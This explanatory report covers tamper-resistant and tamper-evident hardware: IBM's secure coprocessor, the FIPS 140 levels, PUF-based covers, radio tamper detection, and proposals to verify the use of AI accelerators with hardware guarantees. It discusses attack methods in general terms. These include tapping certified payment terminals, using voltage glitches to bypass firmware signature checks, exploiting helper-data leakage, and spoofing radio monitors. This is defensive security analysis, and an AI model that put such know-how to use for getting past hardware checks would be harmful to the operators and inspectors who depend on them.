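A bank that receives a message from a distant card needs to know that the card is genuine and intact. IBM had each card generate a pair of mathematically linked keys inside its enclosure at the factory. The card kept the private key in its protected memory and released the public key. The factory then signed a certificate stating that anything able to sign messages with the matching private key was a real, untampered card. If someone opened the card, it would erase the private key and could no longer sign messages.

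These enclosures use anti-evidence with an electronic inspection. An intruder can rebuild the enclosure perfectly and still fail, because the inspection checks for the key, not the enclosure's appearance.

Smith and Weingart, at IBM, chose this approach partly because they distrusted tamper-evident hardware. They feared that someone could open, modify and reassemble a card well enough to fool trained analysts. They also doubted that anyone suitable would inspect a card, since the user might be the attacker, and the manufacturer, which had the skill, might not want to be liable for passing one that had been tampered with. Their view of visual inspection was much the same as that of Johnston's team, which worked on a different kind of product.

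The certificate is only as reliable as the factory that issues it. Smith and Weingart suggest that a suspicious customer open and examine a random sample of cards. If 5% of a large batch were rigged, opening 60 cards would give a 95% chance of finding at least one rigged card, assuming the examiner could recognise it. The customer would lose the 60 cards. He could also have the remaining cards generate new keys after delivery and issue his own certificates for them.

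A mesh doesn't protect a key from bad software inside the enclosure. The IBM team assumed that any updatable software might be malicious, and added a separate controller that restricted access to memory. When the card restarted, it ran its most trusted program first, then passed control to less trusted ones. At each step, the controller blocked access to the earlier programs' secrets, and only a full restart could restore it. A flaw in an application therefore wouldn't expose the key that proved the card was genuine.

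### What the four security levels require

The United States sets requirements for such devices in a standard called FIPS 140, whose current version, FIPS 140-3, dates from 2019. It has four levels, with these main requirements for physical security:

- Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality components and no special protection against tampering.
- Level 2 requires the device to show evidence of tampering. Tamper-evident seals or coatings are enough, and pick-resistant locks on the covers are an alternative.
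- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or hard coating, and circuitry that erases the secrets if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires a complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets, along with protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

A Level 2 certificate can therefore depend on the same kind of adhesive label that the Los Alamos team defeated with simple tools. The standard does not make the label harder to replace, and someone still has to inspect the label properly.

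Devices at Level 3 also vary. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) compares the published descriptions of some commercial modules. Amazon's key-management module, which had Level 3 physical security, had a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal tamper switch. Another module used a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. A switch detects an opened cover, whereas a mesh can also detect a hole made elsewhere in the box. A buyer who compares only the level numbers may miss this difference.

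#### How a laboratory tests a module

IBM's card earned the first Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. A manufacturer could claim compliance without any outside check, but to claim validation, it needed tests by an independent laboratory and a review by the US and Canadian governments. US law has required validated modules for government use since 1997.

*Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes the validation of IBM's card at Level 4. The laboratory could try any physical attack it could think of, and the card had to resist them all. IBM also had to supply a mathematical model of the software and a proof that the software was secure within that model. Its documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages.

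The hardest physical requirement to define was how small a hole the card had to detect. Read literally, the standard required it to detect any hole, however small, which nobody could guarantee or test. IBM, the laboratory and the US standards agency eventually agreed on a limit based on the best drilling technology of the time. A Level 4 certificate of that period therefore meant only that the laboratory had found no undetected way in within that limit, and a future attacker with finer tools might still get in.

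Smith and colleagues also thought the gap between Levels 3 and 4 was too wide. Under FIPS 140-1, just encasing a circuit in resin could be enough for Level 3, while a Level 4 device had to detect almost any penetration. They proposed an intermediate level whose mesh could miss holes 10 to 100 times larger than a Level 4 mesh could. Such a mesh would have been cheaper to manufacture. Making the protective package on a production line had been at least as complex as designing it.

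This is stronger evidence than most of the Los Alamos seal results in one respect, because the inspection is electronic and doesn't depend on a guard noticing a scratch. But a certificate still means that a laboratory failed to find an attack, which depends on its skill and how long it tried. Smith and Weingart acknowledged that no provably tamper-proof system existed and called physical security a race between defender and attacker.

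### Certified payment terminals that failed

Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, computer scientists at Cambridge, reported a different limit of certification in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008). They examined two widely used, certified payment terminals, the devices into which shoppers insert a card and type a PIN. They showed that someone with basic technical skills could cheaply tap the communication between card and terminal and obtain card details and PINs.

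The individual protections in the terminals mostly worked as intended, but the designers combined them in a way that let data pass through a place the tamper protection did not adequately cover. Even a reliable mesh can't protect information that travels outside the compartment it guards. Similarly, an intruder can get into a sealed container by leaving the seal alone and going through the wall.

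Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson also blamed the incentives in certification. Manufacturers want a certificate quickly and cheaply, and a laboratory that depends on their business has little reason to be strict. The terminals' failure shows that a buyer should ask what the evaluators counted as inside the protected boundary, who paid them, and whether outsiders can read their report. The terminals were certified under schemes other than FIPS 140, so their failure is not evidence that Level 4 modules are weak.

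Smith and colleagues had raised a related concern about FIPS 140-1 nine years earlier. A module may depend on keys that its operators keep elsewhere, and the standard did not cover how they stored those keys. It also did not cover how the first user could tell that no one had tampered with a new module on its way from the factory.

The best modules used by banks and governments appear to withstand all known physical attacks. Security is more likely to fail because of insecure software running on the module or insecure equipment connected to it. This record is encouraging for the enclosure, but it provides little evidence about the security of a new system that contains one.

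### False alarms and transport

An enclosure that erases its key has to do so before it is clear whether an attack will succeed. Any condition that could help an attacker must therefore trigger the erasure, even if the cause is harmless. Smith and Weingart give storage at low temperatures and a mishandled battery change as examples of harmless causes.

IBM generated each card's keys at the factory so that nobody could alter the card beforehand. The card then had to stay within its safe storage temperatures, including in trucks and warehouses. Generating the keys after delivery would have avoided this, but IBM would have had to trust that nobody had modified the card on the way. Other makers face the same trade-off. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial module that treats any temperature below −20 °C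 or above 100 °C as tampering. In some countries, an unheated warehouse could get that cold on a winter night.

#### Why IBM would not revive an erased card

A false alarm erases a card's secrets but leaves the card working. IBM wanted to save such cards because they were expensive, but an attacker could produce one that looked identical by opening a card, modifying it and putting it back together. Smith and Weingart called the problem of distinguishing the two "basically unsolvable", because the attacker can examine and copy everything that remains in an erased card.

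The card's designers worked out a compromise in which a trusted authority could revive a card. The process would erase anything left in it, and the card would then need a new certificate, which could show that it had been revived. The product team decided that even this was too risky and did not offer it, so a false alarm permanently disabled the customer's card.

Banks can tolerate this if they keep copies of their keys in other modules. It is harder for an inspector who relies on the module for evidence, because an erased key doesn't show whether the cause was an attack or cold weather. If accidental erasures far outnumber attacks, as false rejects can with seals, the inspector will have little reason to suspect the few modules that the owner broke into.

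An owner could also erase a key on purpose to avoid an inspection, then blame the weather. Erasure makes it very hard to pass off an opened module as intact, but a cheater can still claim that an attack was an accident. The inspector therefore needs a rule for what happens when a module fails, such as an immediate visit or a limit on how many failures an owner may report.

### Batteries, heat and repair

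Götte and Scheuermann note that a hardware security module needs constant power and destroys its contents, including the key, if the power fails. Garb and colleagues say that batteries shorten the life of these devices and make them more sensitive to their surroundings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the battery for a proposed AI chip enclosure could go inside or outside it. A battery inside is better protected, but nobody can replace it without opening the enclosure. Putting it outside makes it easier to replace, but a technician who interrupts the supply may erase the key.

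Some researchers are trying to do without the battery by deriving the key from irregularities in the enclosure. Garb and colleagues study this approach, as does *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025).

Heat is a problem because the enclosure can't have open vents. In IBM's 1998 card, heat from the circuit had to pass through the resin, the mesh and the outer shield, which was manageable for a 66-megahertz processor. Scaling up that design would probably not work for a chip that uses hundreds of watts. Such a chip would need a metal plate or coolant pipes to carry heat through the barrier, and the designer would have to ensure that an attacker couldn't get in beside them.

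Repair is even more restricted. Nobody could open IBM's card to examine or fix it, so a failed component meant a new card. IBM allowed remote software updates, and the card kept the old copy of its update program until the new one was installed, so that a power cut couldn't leave it unusable. The owner of an expensive processor would have to weigh the protection against the cost of discarding the whole unit when a cheap part inside it failed.

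### Rotating meshes and radio

Conventional designers respond to finer drills by making finer meshes. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) propose spinning the mesh around the circuit instead. The mesh can be coarser because an attacker would have to work on it while it moves at high speed. Their *Tech Report* (2021) explains that commercial accelerometers and gyroscopes, the motion sensors found in phones, can easily detect an attempt to stop the rotation.

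This design could make strong enclosures easier to build because it relies less on delicate manufacturing. A mesh that does not touch the circuit might also leave room for cooling air. But a motor and bearings can wear out, and the backup power supply has to keep the mesh turning as well as run the sensors. A mechanical fault would look like an attack. The design would need open-ended laboratory testing like that done on IBM's card before a buyer could compare the two.

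Meshes are also difficult to extend to a whole server. Staat and colleagues propose monitoring the inside of the case with radio signals. Metal walls and components reflect the signals in a characteristic pattern, which changes when someone inserts an object or moves a part. The method could cover a large space without wrapping it in fine conductors. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that the prototype's detection tests had used only metal probes. Plastic or ceramic tools may disturb the signals less. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) combines the method with a surface whose reflections the system can change electronically.

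### Reading a secret without opening the box

All these designs respond to someone entering the enclosure, but an attacker may be able to learn about a secret from outside by measuring the device's behavior while it uses the secret. Smith and colleagues warned in 1999 that researchers had extracted information from devices' power consumption, and recommended that the standard state clearly whether it covered such attacks.

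A newer variant uses radio waves. *Hacking the “unhackable” chips*, an article in the security newsletter it4sec, describes research in which an attacker transmits electromagnetic waves at a shielded device and studies the reflections, for example through the cable of its power adapter. The article gives the impression that most shielded systems are vulnerable, but cites no survey to support this. Even one successful case matters for this kind of enclosure, because the attacker breaks no conductors and the key remains in memory. The circuit and its cables therefore have to prevent the leak themselves.

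## Enclosures whose own irregularities form the key

An enclosure needs no battery if the device inside it stores no key. Each time the device starts, it measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure and calculates the key from them. An intruder finds no key to steal while the power is off, and if breaking in damages the enclosure, the device can no longer calculate the right key.

Engineers call such a measurement a physical unclonable function, or PUF. It depends on random manufacturing variations that even the maker can't reproduce. Vincent Immler and colleagues built covers of this kind for circuit boards in 2018 and 2019, and most of the evidence below concerns their design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Immler co-wrote, lists robust protection against tampering as an open problem for AI chips.

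### From capacitances to a key

The cover contains two layers of copper electrodes with an insulating film between them. Wherever an electrode in one layer crosses one in the other, the two form a small capacitor. Manufacturing variations give each capacitor a slightly different capacitance.

Garb and colleagues describe the 2018 prototype, B-TREPID, as an envelope that wraps round the casing of a circuit board. It measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 millimetres thick. It has two layers of 16 electrodes, which are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart. Copper sheets on the outside shield them from electrical interference. A circuit inside groups one layer's electrodes into eight pairs. For each pair, it measures the difference between the two electrodes' capacitances to each of the 16 electrodes in the other layer. This gives 128 measurements, or cells. The 2019 prototype,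 COVER, uses the same principle but protects only the top or bottom of a board.

Across 115 COVERs, the cells varied with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). Repeated readings of a single COVER varied by only 1.7 femtofarads, so the variation that forms the fingerprint is about 17 times as large as the measurement noise. Reading all 128 cells takes about 50 milliseconds.

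The device turns these readings into a key as follows:

1. At the factory, it measures the cells and subtracts the average of each group of 16, which removes offsets that affect a whole group.
2. It divides the range of possible values into numbered intervals and replaces each reading with the number of its interval. The result is a string of digits.
3. It picks a random key and adds redundancy to it with an error-correcting code. It then adds the coded key to the fingerprint digits and stores only the sum, which engineers call helper data.
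4. At every later start, it measures the cover again, subtracts the new digits from the helper data and corrects any errors. What remains is the key.
5. It uses this key to decrypt its other secrets. If decryption fails, it raises an alarm and erases them.

The helper data should be useless to someone who doesn't know the fingerprint, since he can't subtract it. Because the key is a random number and not the fingerprint itself, the owner can also replace the key after delivery, which could ease the problem IBM faced with keys generated at the factory. If the device first recovers its factory key, the customer has evidence that the cover arrived intact, and the device can then pick a new key.

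### A toy example

Suppose a cover has eight cells with readings between 0 and 79. The tens digit of a reading gives its interval, so 23 becomes 2 and 8 becomes 0. The device stores how far each reading lies from the middle of its interval, so that it can shift later readings by the same amount. The key is 5 2, and the code repeats each digit four times. Sums wrap around at 8, so 6 + 5 = 11 becomes 3.

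| At the factory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 23 | 61 | 8 | 47 | 35 | 72 | 14 | 38 |
| Fingerprint digit | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Stored shift | +2 | +4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Coded key | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stored sum | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The device stores the shifts and the sums and erases everything else. Later it measures again, first with ordinary noise and then after someone has cut an electrode that serves cells 5, 6 and 7.

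| At a later start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with noise | 25 | 59 | 9 | 46 | 33 | 74 | 13 | 31 |
| Digit after the shift | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Stored sum minus digit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reading with damage | 25 | 59 | 9 | 46 | 58 | 20 | 66 | 37 |
| Digit after the shift | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Stored sum minus digit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

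With ordinary noise, the reading in cell 2 falls from 61 to 59, which would have changed its digit if the device had not stored the shift. Cell 8 drifts too far for the shift to correct and gives a 3, but the other three of the last four cells still give a 2, so a majority vote recovers the key. After the damage, the last four cells give 0, 7, 5 and 2, so there is no majority and the device cannot recover the second half of its key.

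If the attacker knows which electrode he cut, he can still recover the correct digit, 2, by ignoring cells 5, 6 and 7 and reading cell 8. If he had damaged only one cell, the majority vote would have corrected the key. Both recoveries are possible because of the redundancy that lets the device tolerate noise.

Helper data can also leak information about the fingerprint. The stored sums for cells 1 and 2 are 7 and 3, and both contain the same key digit, so anyone who reads them learns that the two fingerprint digits differ by 4. A practical design therefore needs a better code than simple repetition.

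The stored shifts can also leak information. Designers often make the intervals narrow in the middle of the range and wide at the ends, so that every digit is equally likely. A large shift therefore reveals that the reading came from a wide interval. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, by Georg Maringer and Matthias Hiller, uses a known remedy in which the device stores the fraction of the interval's probability that lies below the reading. A value of 0.3, for example, is equally likely in every interval, so it doesn't reveal which interval the reading came from.

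### Forgiving heat but not a small hole

In Immler's covers, the code has to correct many errors. Earlier work on the design used 40 intervals, each 6.7 femtofarads wide. Garb and colleagues write that this width covers 99.99% of the noise, but a reading in the middle of an interval has only half that width on either side, which covers about 95%. On average, about seven of the 128 digits would therefore be wrong at each startup, even at a constant temperature.

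Heat adds larger errors. When a cover warmed from 20 °C to 60 °C, most cells' readings changed by less than about 9 femtofarads, but some changed by 20, or three intervals. Humidity and ageing also change the readings, but Garb and colleagues analysed only temperature, so their results don't show how a cover would behave after ten years in service.

Drilling changes the readings more than heat does, but the device's processing hides part of the change. In the raw readings, a hole increased the standard deviation across the cells by about 44 femtofarads. After the device subtracted the group averages, the increase was only about 11, compared with about 3 for heat. This subtraction, the first step in the list above, makes the cover more reliable but also makes drilling harder to distinguish from heat.

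The device can't treat an extreme reading as proof of an attack, because an undamaged cover sometimes produces one. It also can't keep only its most stable cells, because that would leave blind spots where a hole did not affect the key. Immler and Uppund proposed a code that corrects a digit if it has slipped into a neighbouring interval, but not if it has moved further. Garb and colleagues consider this a simple way to make the key sensitive to damage, but the code doesn't use the fact that a hole produces errors in clusters.

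### The wiretap model

Garb and colleagues instead adapted a theory of eavesdropping that Aaron Wyner published in 1975. Wyner imagined a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropper who hears the same message over a noisier line. If the eavesdropper's line is noisier, the sender can use a code that the receiver can decode and the eavesdropper can't. The amount that the sender can transmit in secret is

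*secret information = what the receiver learns − what the eavesdropper learns.*

In the cover, the message is the coded key from the factory. The receiver is the undamaged device when it starts up later, with only noise and temperature errors in its readings. The eavesdropper is an attacker whose readings also contain errors from the damage he caused.

The 2022 design uses polar codes, which turn the 128 digits into 128 coded positions, some much more reliable than others. The designers simulated 100,000 fingerprints, with and without damage, to find which positions the device and an attacker could read. With eight intervals, the undamaged device could reliably read 102 positions. The attacker could also read 22 of those, so the design fills them with random digits. It fixes the 26 unreliable positions at zero and uses the remaining 80 for the secret.

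Each digit encodes three bits, so the 102 positions hold 306 bits, including the random filler. Garb and colleagues estimated that an attacker with a damaged cover would still have to try about 2^100 possibilities, or 100 bits of security. In their simulations at 20 °C, the device failed to recover its key one to four times per million starts. The code is designed for temperatures from 5 °C to 35 °C.

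At that failure rate, a device that starts once a day would wrongly lock itself at most about once every 700 years. But the figure is for a constant temperature, and a cover that has aged or absorbed moisture might fail more often. Unlike a battery-backed module, a switched-off cover can't raise a false alarm in a cold warehouse. It only has to give the right readings when it is back within its temperature range.

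#### How small a hole

The prototypes were designed to detect holes of 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres, and the security estimate applies only to holes of about that size. Garb and colleagues acknowledge that lasers can make holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide. They argue that such a hole would be hard to use, because deeper holes have to be wider and the shaft of a commercial probing needle would not fit. A thicker casing would increase the depth an attacker has to reach. These arguments are reasonable, but they mean that the defence against very narrow holes depends on the casing and the available tools, because the code can't respond to a hole that barely changes the readings.

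### The 2025 analysis

Maringer and Hiller showed that the 2022 design could not deliver its claimed 100 bits of security. A hole that cuts one electrode in each layer destroys 23 of the 128 cells. Sixteen cells use the pair that contains one of the cut electrodes, eight use the other cut electrode, and one cell is counted in both groups. At three bits per cell, the attacker is missing only 69 bits of the fingerprint. He can read the other 105 cells about as well as the device can, and he knows which cells the hole destroyed because covers of the same design have the same layout.

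Going from 100 bits to 69 makes the search about two billion times shorter. Germany's federal cybersecurity office recommends at least 120 bits. Garb and colleagues quote an estimate from the original B-TREPID work that a 0.3-millimetre hole would remove 80 bits of information. That estimate should already have raised doubts about a claim of 100 bits.

The general result is a short formula. In the simplest case, the attacker taps the wire that carries the digitised readings and records them once before the device notices the damage. For a cover with very many cells, the number of secure key bits per cell is then at most

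*I × p,*

where *I* is the information that a later reading gives about the original digit and *p* is the share of cells that the attacker destroys. It follows from Wyner's subtraction. The device learns *I* bits per cell, and the attacker learns the same amount from the share 1 − *p* that he leaves intact, so the difference is *I* − *I*(1 − *p*) = *I* × *p*.

With eight equally likely intervals, *I* is about 2.98 bits, so a hole that destroys 18% of the cells allows about 0.54 secure bits per cell, or 69 bits from 128 cells. Under this formula, the security comes entirely from the damage. If an attacker gets in without destroying any cells, *p* is zero and the key provides no security, however long it is.

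#### How many cells a cover needs

By this formula, 239 cells would give 128 bits of security. But the formula describes an average over a very large number of cells, and a cover with a few hundred needs a margin for chance variation. The margin per cell shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cells. It grows if the designer wants fewer failed starts or more certainty that the attacker learns nothing. For each case, Maringer and Hiller calculated the number of cells below which no code of this kind can work and a number for which they could show that a suitable code exists. These are their results for eight equally likely intervals and one failed start in a million.

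| Share of cells destroyed | Security | Minimum number of cells | Number known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 128 bits | 459 | 1,508 |
| 18% | 256 bits | 760 | 2,916 |
| 10% | 128 bits | 850 | 3,178 |
| 10% | 256 bits | 1,398 | 6,072 |

Even 100 bits would need at least 389 cells, three times as many as either prototype has. Using only four intervals slightly lowers the number of cells known to be enough for 128 bits, to 1,399. The real requirement could be anywhere between the two columns, which are far apart.

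The enclosure would need finer electrodes as well as more of them, so that the same drill cuts more electrodes. Doubling the number in each layer would give 512 cells, more than the current minimum for 128 bits. But if a hole still cut just one pair and one electrode, it would destroy only 47 cells, or 9%, and the minimum would rise above 850. Maringer and Hiller think that a feasible reduction in electrode size would provide enough cells.

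They also considered a stronger attacker who can measure the electrodes directly, as often and as precisely as he likes. They assumed that he would need more holes and would destroy 36% of the cells. On that assumption, about 1,400 cells with four intervals would still be enough. With 32 equally likely intervals, they could no longer show that any secure key was possible, because the attacker could average out the noise and distinguish narrow intervals that the device itself often confuses. They recommend designing the hardware to rule out such measurements.

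The analysis covers random measurement noise but not temperature, humidity or ageing, so a cover used in the field may need more cells than the table suggests. It is a theoretical check by close colleagues of the 2022 team. Maringer was at the same university, and Garb's paper thanks him for discussions, but the analysis still reports a serious flaw in the earlier claim.

Both papers rely on measurements and drilling data from the covers' development. An earlier study led by Garb examined micro-drilling, magnetic probing and attempts to bypass the electrodes. Neither paper reports that an outside team tried to extract a key from a finished cover. There is therefore good evidence that a 0.3-millimetre hole changes the readings, but much weaker evidence that the covers would prevent a determined attacker from recovering the key.

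### Watching a whole computer by radio

The radio method of Staat and colleagues could monitor a whole server. It uses two antennas inside the metal case, one to transmit and one to receive, and compares the signal across many frequencies with a reference recorded when the case was known to be intact. *Anti-Tamper Radio* tests the method as an alarm, not as a source of keys. The system needs a battery and treats any loss of power as tampering. Its advantage over a mesh is that an authorised technician can open the case for a repair and then record a new reference.

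Staat and colleagues carried out the attacks themselves, using a robot that pushed metal needles through holes they had drilled in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside.

A running server was harder to monitor because its fans and changing temperature also disturb the signal. The team took 300 readings while varying the workload and dropped the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Then, for ten days, the robot inserted a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres deep at 117 positions while the processors alternated between idle and full load.

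With an expensive laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions (97–99%), depending on the time. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions (77–92%). Neither setup produced a false alarm, but only because the team set the alarm threshold after the test, just high enough to avoid one. Ten days of testing on one server can't establish how often the system would raise a false alarm over several years. The processor temperature varied by more than 20 °C, but the team did not test the cold, humidity or shocks that a server might be exposed to in transit.

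The detection rates also exclude places that the radio covered poorly. The robot could reach 170 positions, but the team left out 53, nearly all because they were in a part of the server that the signal hardly reached. Counting those 53 as misses would lower the system's best result to 68%. Extra antennas could reduce the blind area, but the signal is also weak close to the metal walls, so the underside of a motherboard mounted near the bottom of the case would probably be vulnerable.

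Staat and colleagues did not test plastic tools, which they suggest could carry a very thin wire past the radio without being detected. They also kept the measuring equipment outside the case for convenience, but a real system would have to protect its own electronics. As a next step, they propose having outsiders who know exactly how a complete system works try to defeat it.

#### A narrower signal and a smarter attacker

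*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, the 2025 follow-up, does not provide that outside test, because three of its six authors had worked on the original system and the team again attacked it with its own robot. The robot inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres into a desktop computer with 250 holes in its lid. With a frequency band 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected the needle at every position, but such a wide band may break radio regulations and interfere with other equipment. With a band of 20 megahertz, the system missed 77.2% of the insertions. In both cases, the researchers set the threshold so that no reading from the untouched computer caused an alarm.

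A needle disturbs different frequencies depending on where it enters, so measuring only a narrow band often misses the change. To compensate, the researchers installed a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two states that change how radio waves travel through the case. Across 50 random panel settings at the same frequency, the system missed between 36% and 70% of the insertions. The researchers also found that they could choose a good setting without knowing where an attack would come, by minimizing the strength of the received signal.

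The panel is also meant to stop an attacker who transmits a false signal. The original study assumed that nobody could predict how an intrusion would change the radio waves. The follow-up drops this assumption, because an attacker might copy or simulate the computer, work out the change in advance, and transmit a signal that cancels it. If the system keeps switching the panel between secret settings, with a stored reference for each, the attacker doesn't know which signal to send unless he can find out the current setting.

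## What AI compute proposals ask of tamper-evident hardware

Companies train and run the largest AI models on accelerators, chips built for the calculations involved. Several research groups want to use these chips to check what AI developers are doing, including developers in countries that don't trust each other. The checks work only if a chip's owner can't alter it without leaving a trace or losing a secret stored in it. So the proposals borrow from the seals inspectors use at nuclear sites and the key-erasing boxes banks use.

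### Why anyone would check how accelerators are used

In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on such checks, and O'Gara and colleagues wrote up the results. They worry that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that an arms race in military AI could make war more likely. Governments may therefore want developers to report large training runs or stay below an agreed limit. A developer or state that suspects its rivals of ignoring the limit has a reason to ignore it too. Reliable checks would make complying less risky.

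Chips are easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but an AI chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for them would barely affect the rest of the chip industry.

Smuggling is a more immediate concern. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and its prosecutors have accused several people of smuggling them there, in one case through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if owners could prove where their chips were, the government would have less reason to extend its restrictions to countries like these. Chip makers could then keep selling there, which gives them a commercial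 reason to cooperate.

### Why a chip's own report is not enough

Accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already have counters for calculations, memory traffic and power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers these counters the weakest of three ways to measure computation when the owner may cheat. Nvidia intended them for debugging, and the chip's firmware, its low-level software, can access them, so an owner who controls the firmware could change the counts.

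Attestation is meant to solve this problem. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, and it can then sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. Cloud companies offer this as part of confidential computing, which lets a customer check a rented server before sending it private data.

A cloud customer mainly needs protection from other customers and from software on the server. Under a treaty, the suspect is the owner, who can take the server apart in private. Ansari quotes a warning from RAND, a US research organisation, that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could undermine attestation on confidential-computing servers. The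 makers say their products are not meant to resist attacks that require such access.

Checks on a chip's location have the same weakness. In the method Ansari describes, a server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip answers using its secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the key is within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the test locates only the key. If someone extracted it from the chip, a computer in the approved data centre could answer the challenges while the chip worked in another country.

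### The guarantee processor

James Petrie and Onni Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, contains one of the most detailed designs. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, has two parts. A small guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure stops the owner from tampering with the processor or the accelerator. The parts are separate so that different parties can design and make them.

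In the version they recommend developing, a check on a training run would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer's software declares what each operation will do to the accelerator's memory and where the results will go.
2. The guarantee processor reads parts of the memory and repeats a random sample of the calculations to see whether the declarations are true.
3. It also examines the data that passes between accelerators, because one accelerator's work looks much the same whatever the whole cluster is doing.
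4. The processors' logs are combined into a record of the whole job, which software compares with the rule, such as a limit on the total number of calculations.
5. If the job complied, a guarantee processor signs a certificate saying so.

The auditor sees the certificate but not the model, the data or the code. This secrecy matters to a company with trade secrets and even more to a military laboratory. Checking a sample of the work is enough to catch large lies about it, so the guarantee processor can be far less powerful than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 calculating units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

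Under the proposal, the guarantee processor would preferably sit in the network card, which handles traffic between an accelerator and the wider data centre. If all traffic has to pass through the processor, the owner can't easily hide part of it. The processor can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it, which would stop an owner from secretly joining two clusters that each stay below the limit. By the proposal's estimate, encryption on an H100 would use about 3% of the chip's computing power for the fast links between neighbouring accelerators and 11% for all traffic to its main memory.

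Rival states would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and letting each side scan randomly chosen chips to see whether they match it. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and accept a result when two agree. A state that distrusts American chips could then rely partly on its own processor, although the extra processors would give a saboteur more places to interfere.

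#### New chips or old ones

The guarantee processor would be hardest to tamper with if it were part of the accelerator chip. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. According to Ansari, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly estimates 18 months to four years of development followed by four years of deployment. Aarne co-wrote both reports, so the two estimates aren't independent.

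Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished building a new generation of data centres. They therefore favour parts that can be added to existing accelerators. An added part is easier to detach or bypass than a built-in one, so security depends more on the enclosure.

A firmware approach would be faster still to deploy. In RAND's "offline licensing" proposal, as Ansari describes it, an accelerator needs a renewable licence and drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. This requires no new enclosure, but an owner with physical access to the chip can attack the licence check. Petrie and Aarne describe how briefly disturbing the voltage can make an unprotected chip accept firmware without a valid signature.

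Petrie also proposed spreading thousands of tiny licence checks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to disable all of them. Ten thousand checks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage attacks and against measurements that reveal the key. With an enclosure, the designer can put these defences in one place, but the attacker then has only one barrier to break.

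### Which enclosure for which promise

Petrie and Aarne say a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify how someone has used accelerators. A state that cheats on a treaty it has joined wants to look compliant, so leaving evidence of tampering would defeat its purpose. The enclosure is also simpler and quicker to develop, because it probably needs no battery and no mechanism to destroy the chip. They suggest adapting the seals and continuous video used for nuclear material, and note that most data centres already have cameras.

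They say little about how often seals fail. Citing the 2002 Los Alamos survey, they say that "cold-war seals" can apparently be broken, which understates the survey's result. They respond that a cheater would have to open many enclosures, and that opening them across a large share of a data centre would be hard to hide.

This argument depends on how well inspectors recognise an opened enclosure. As an illustration, suppose a state opens 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognise every opened enclosure, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance falls to 26%. If the state can open enclosures without leaving detectable traces, the chance is zero however many they examine.

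#### Promises about the future

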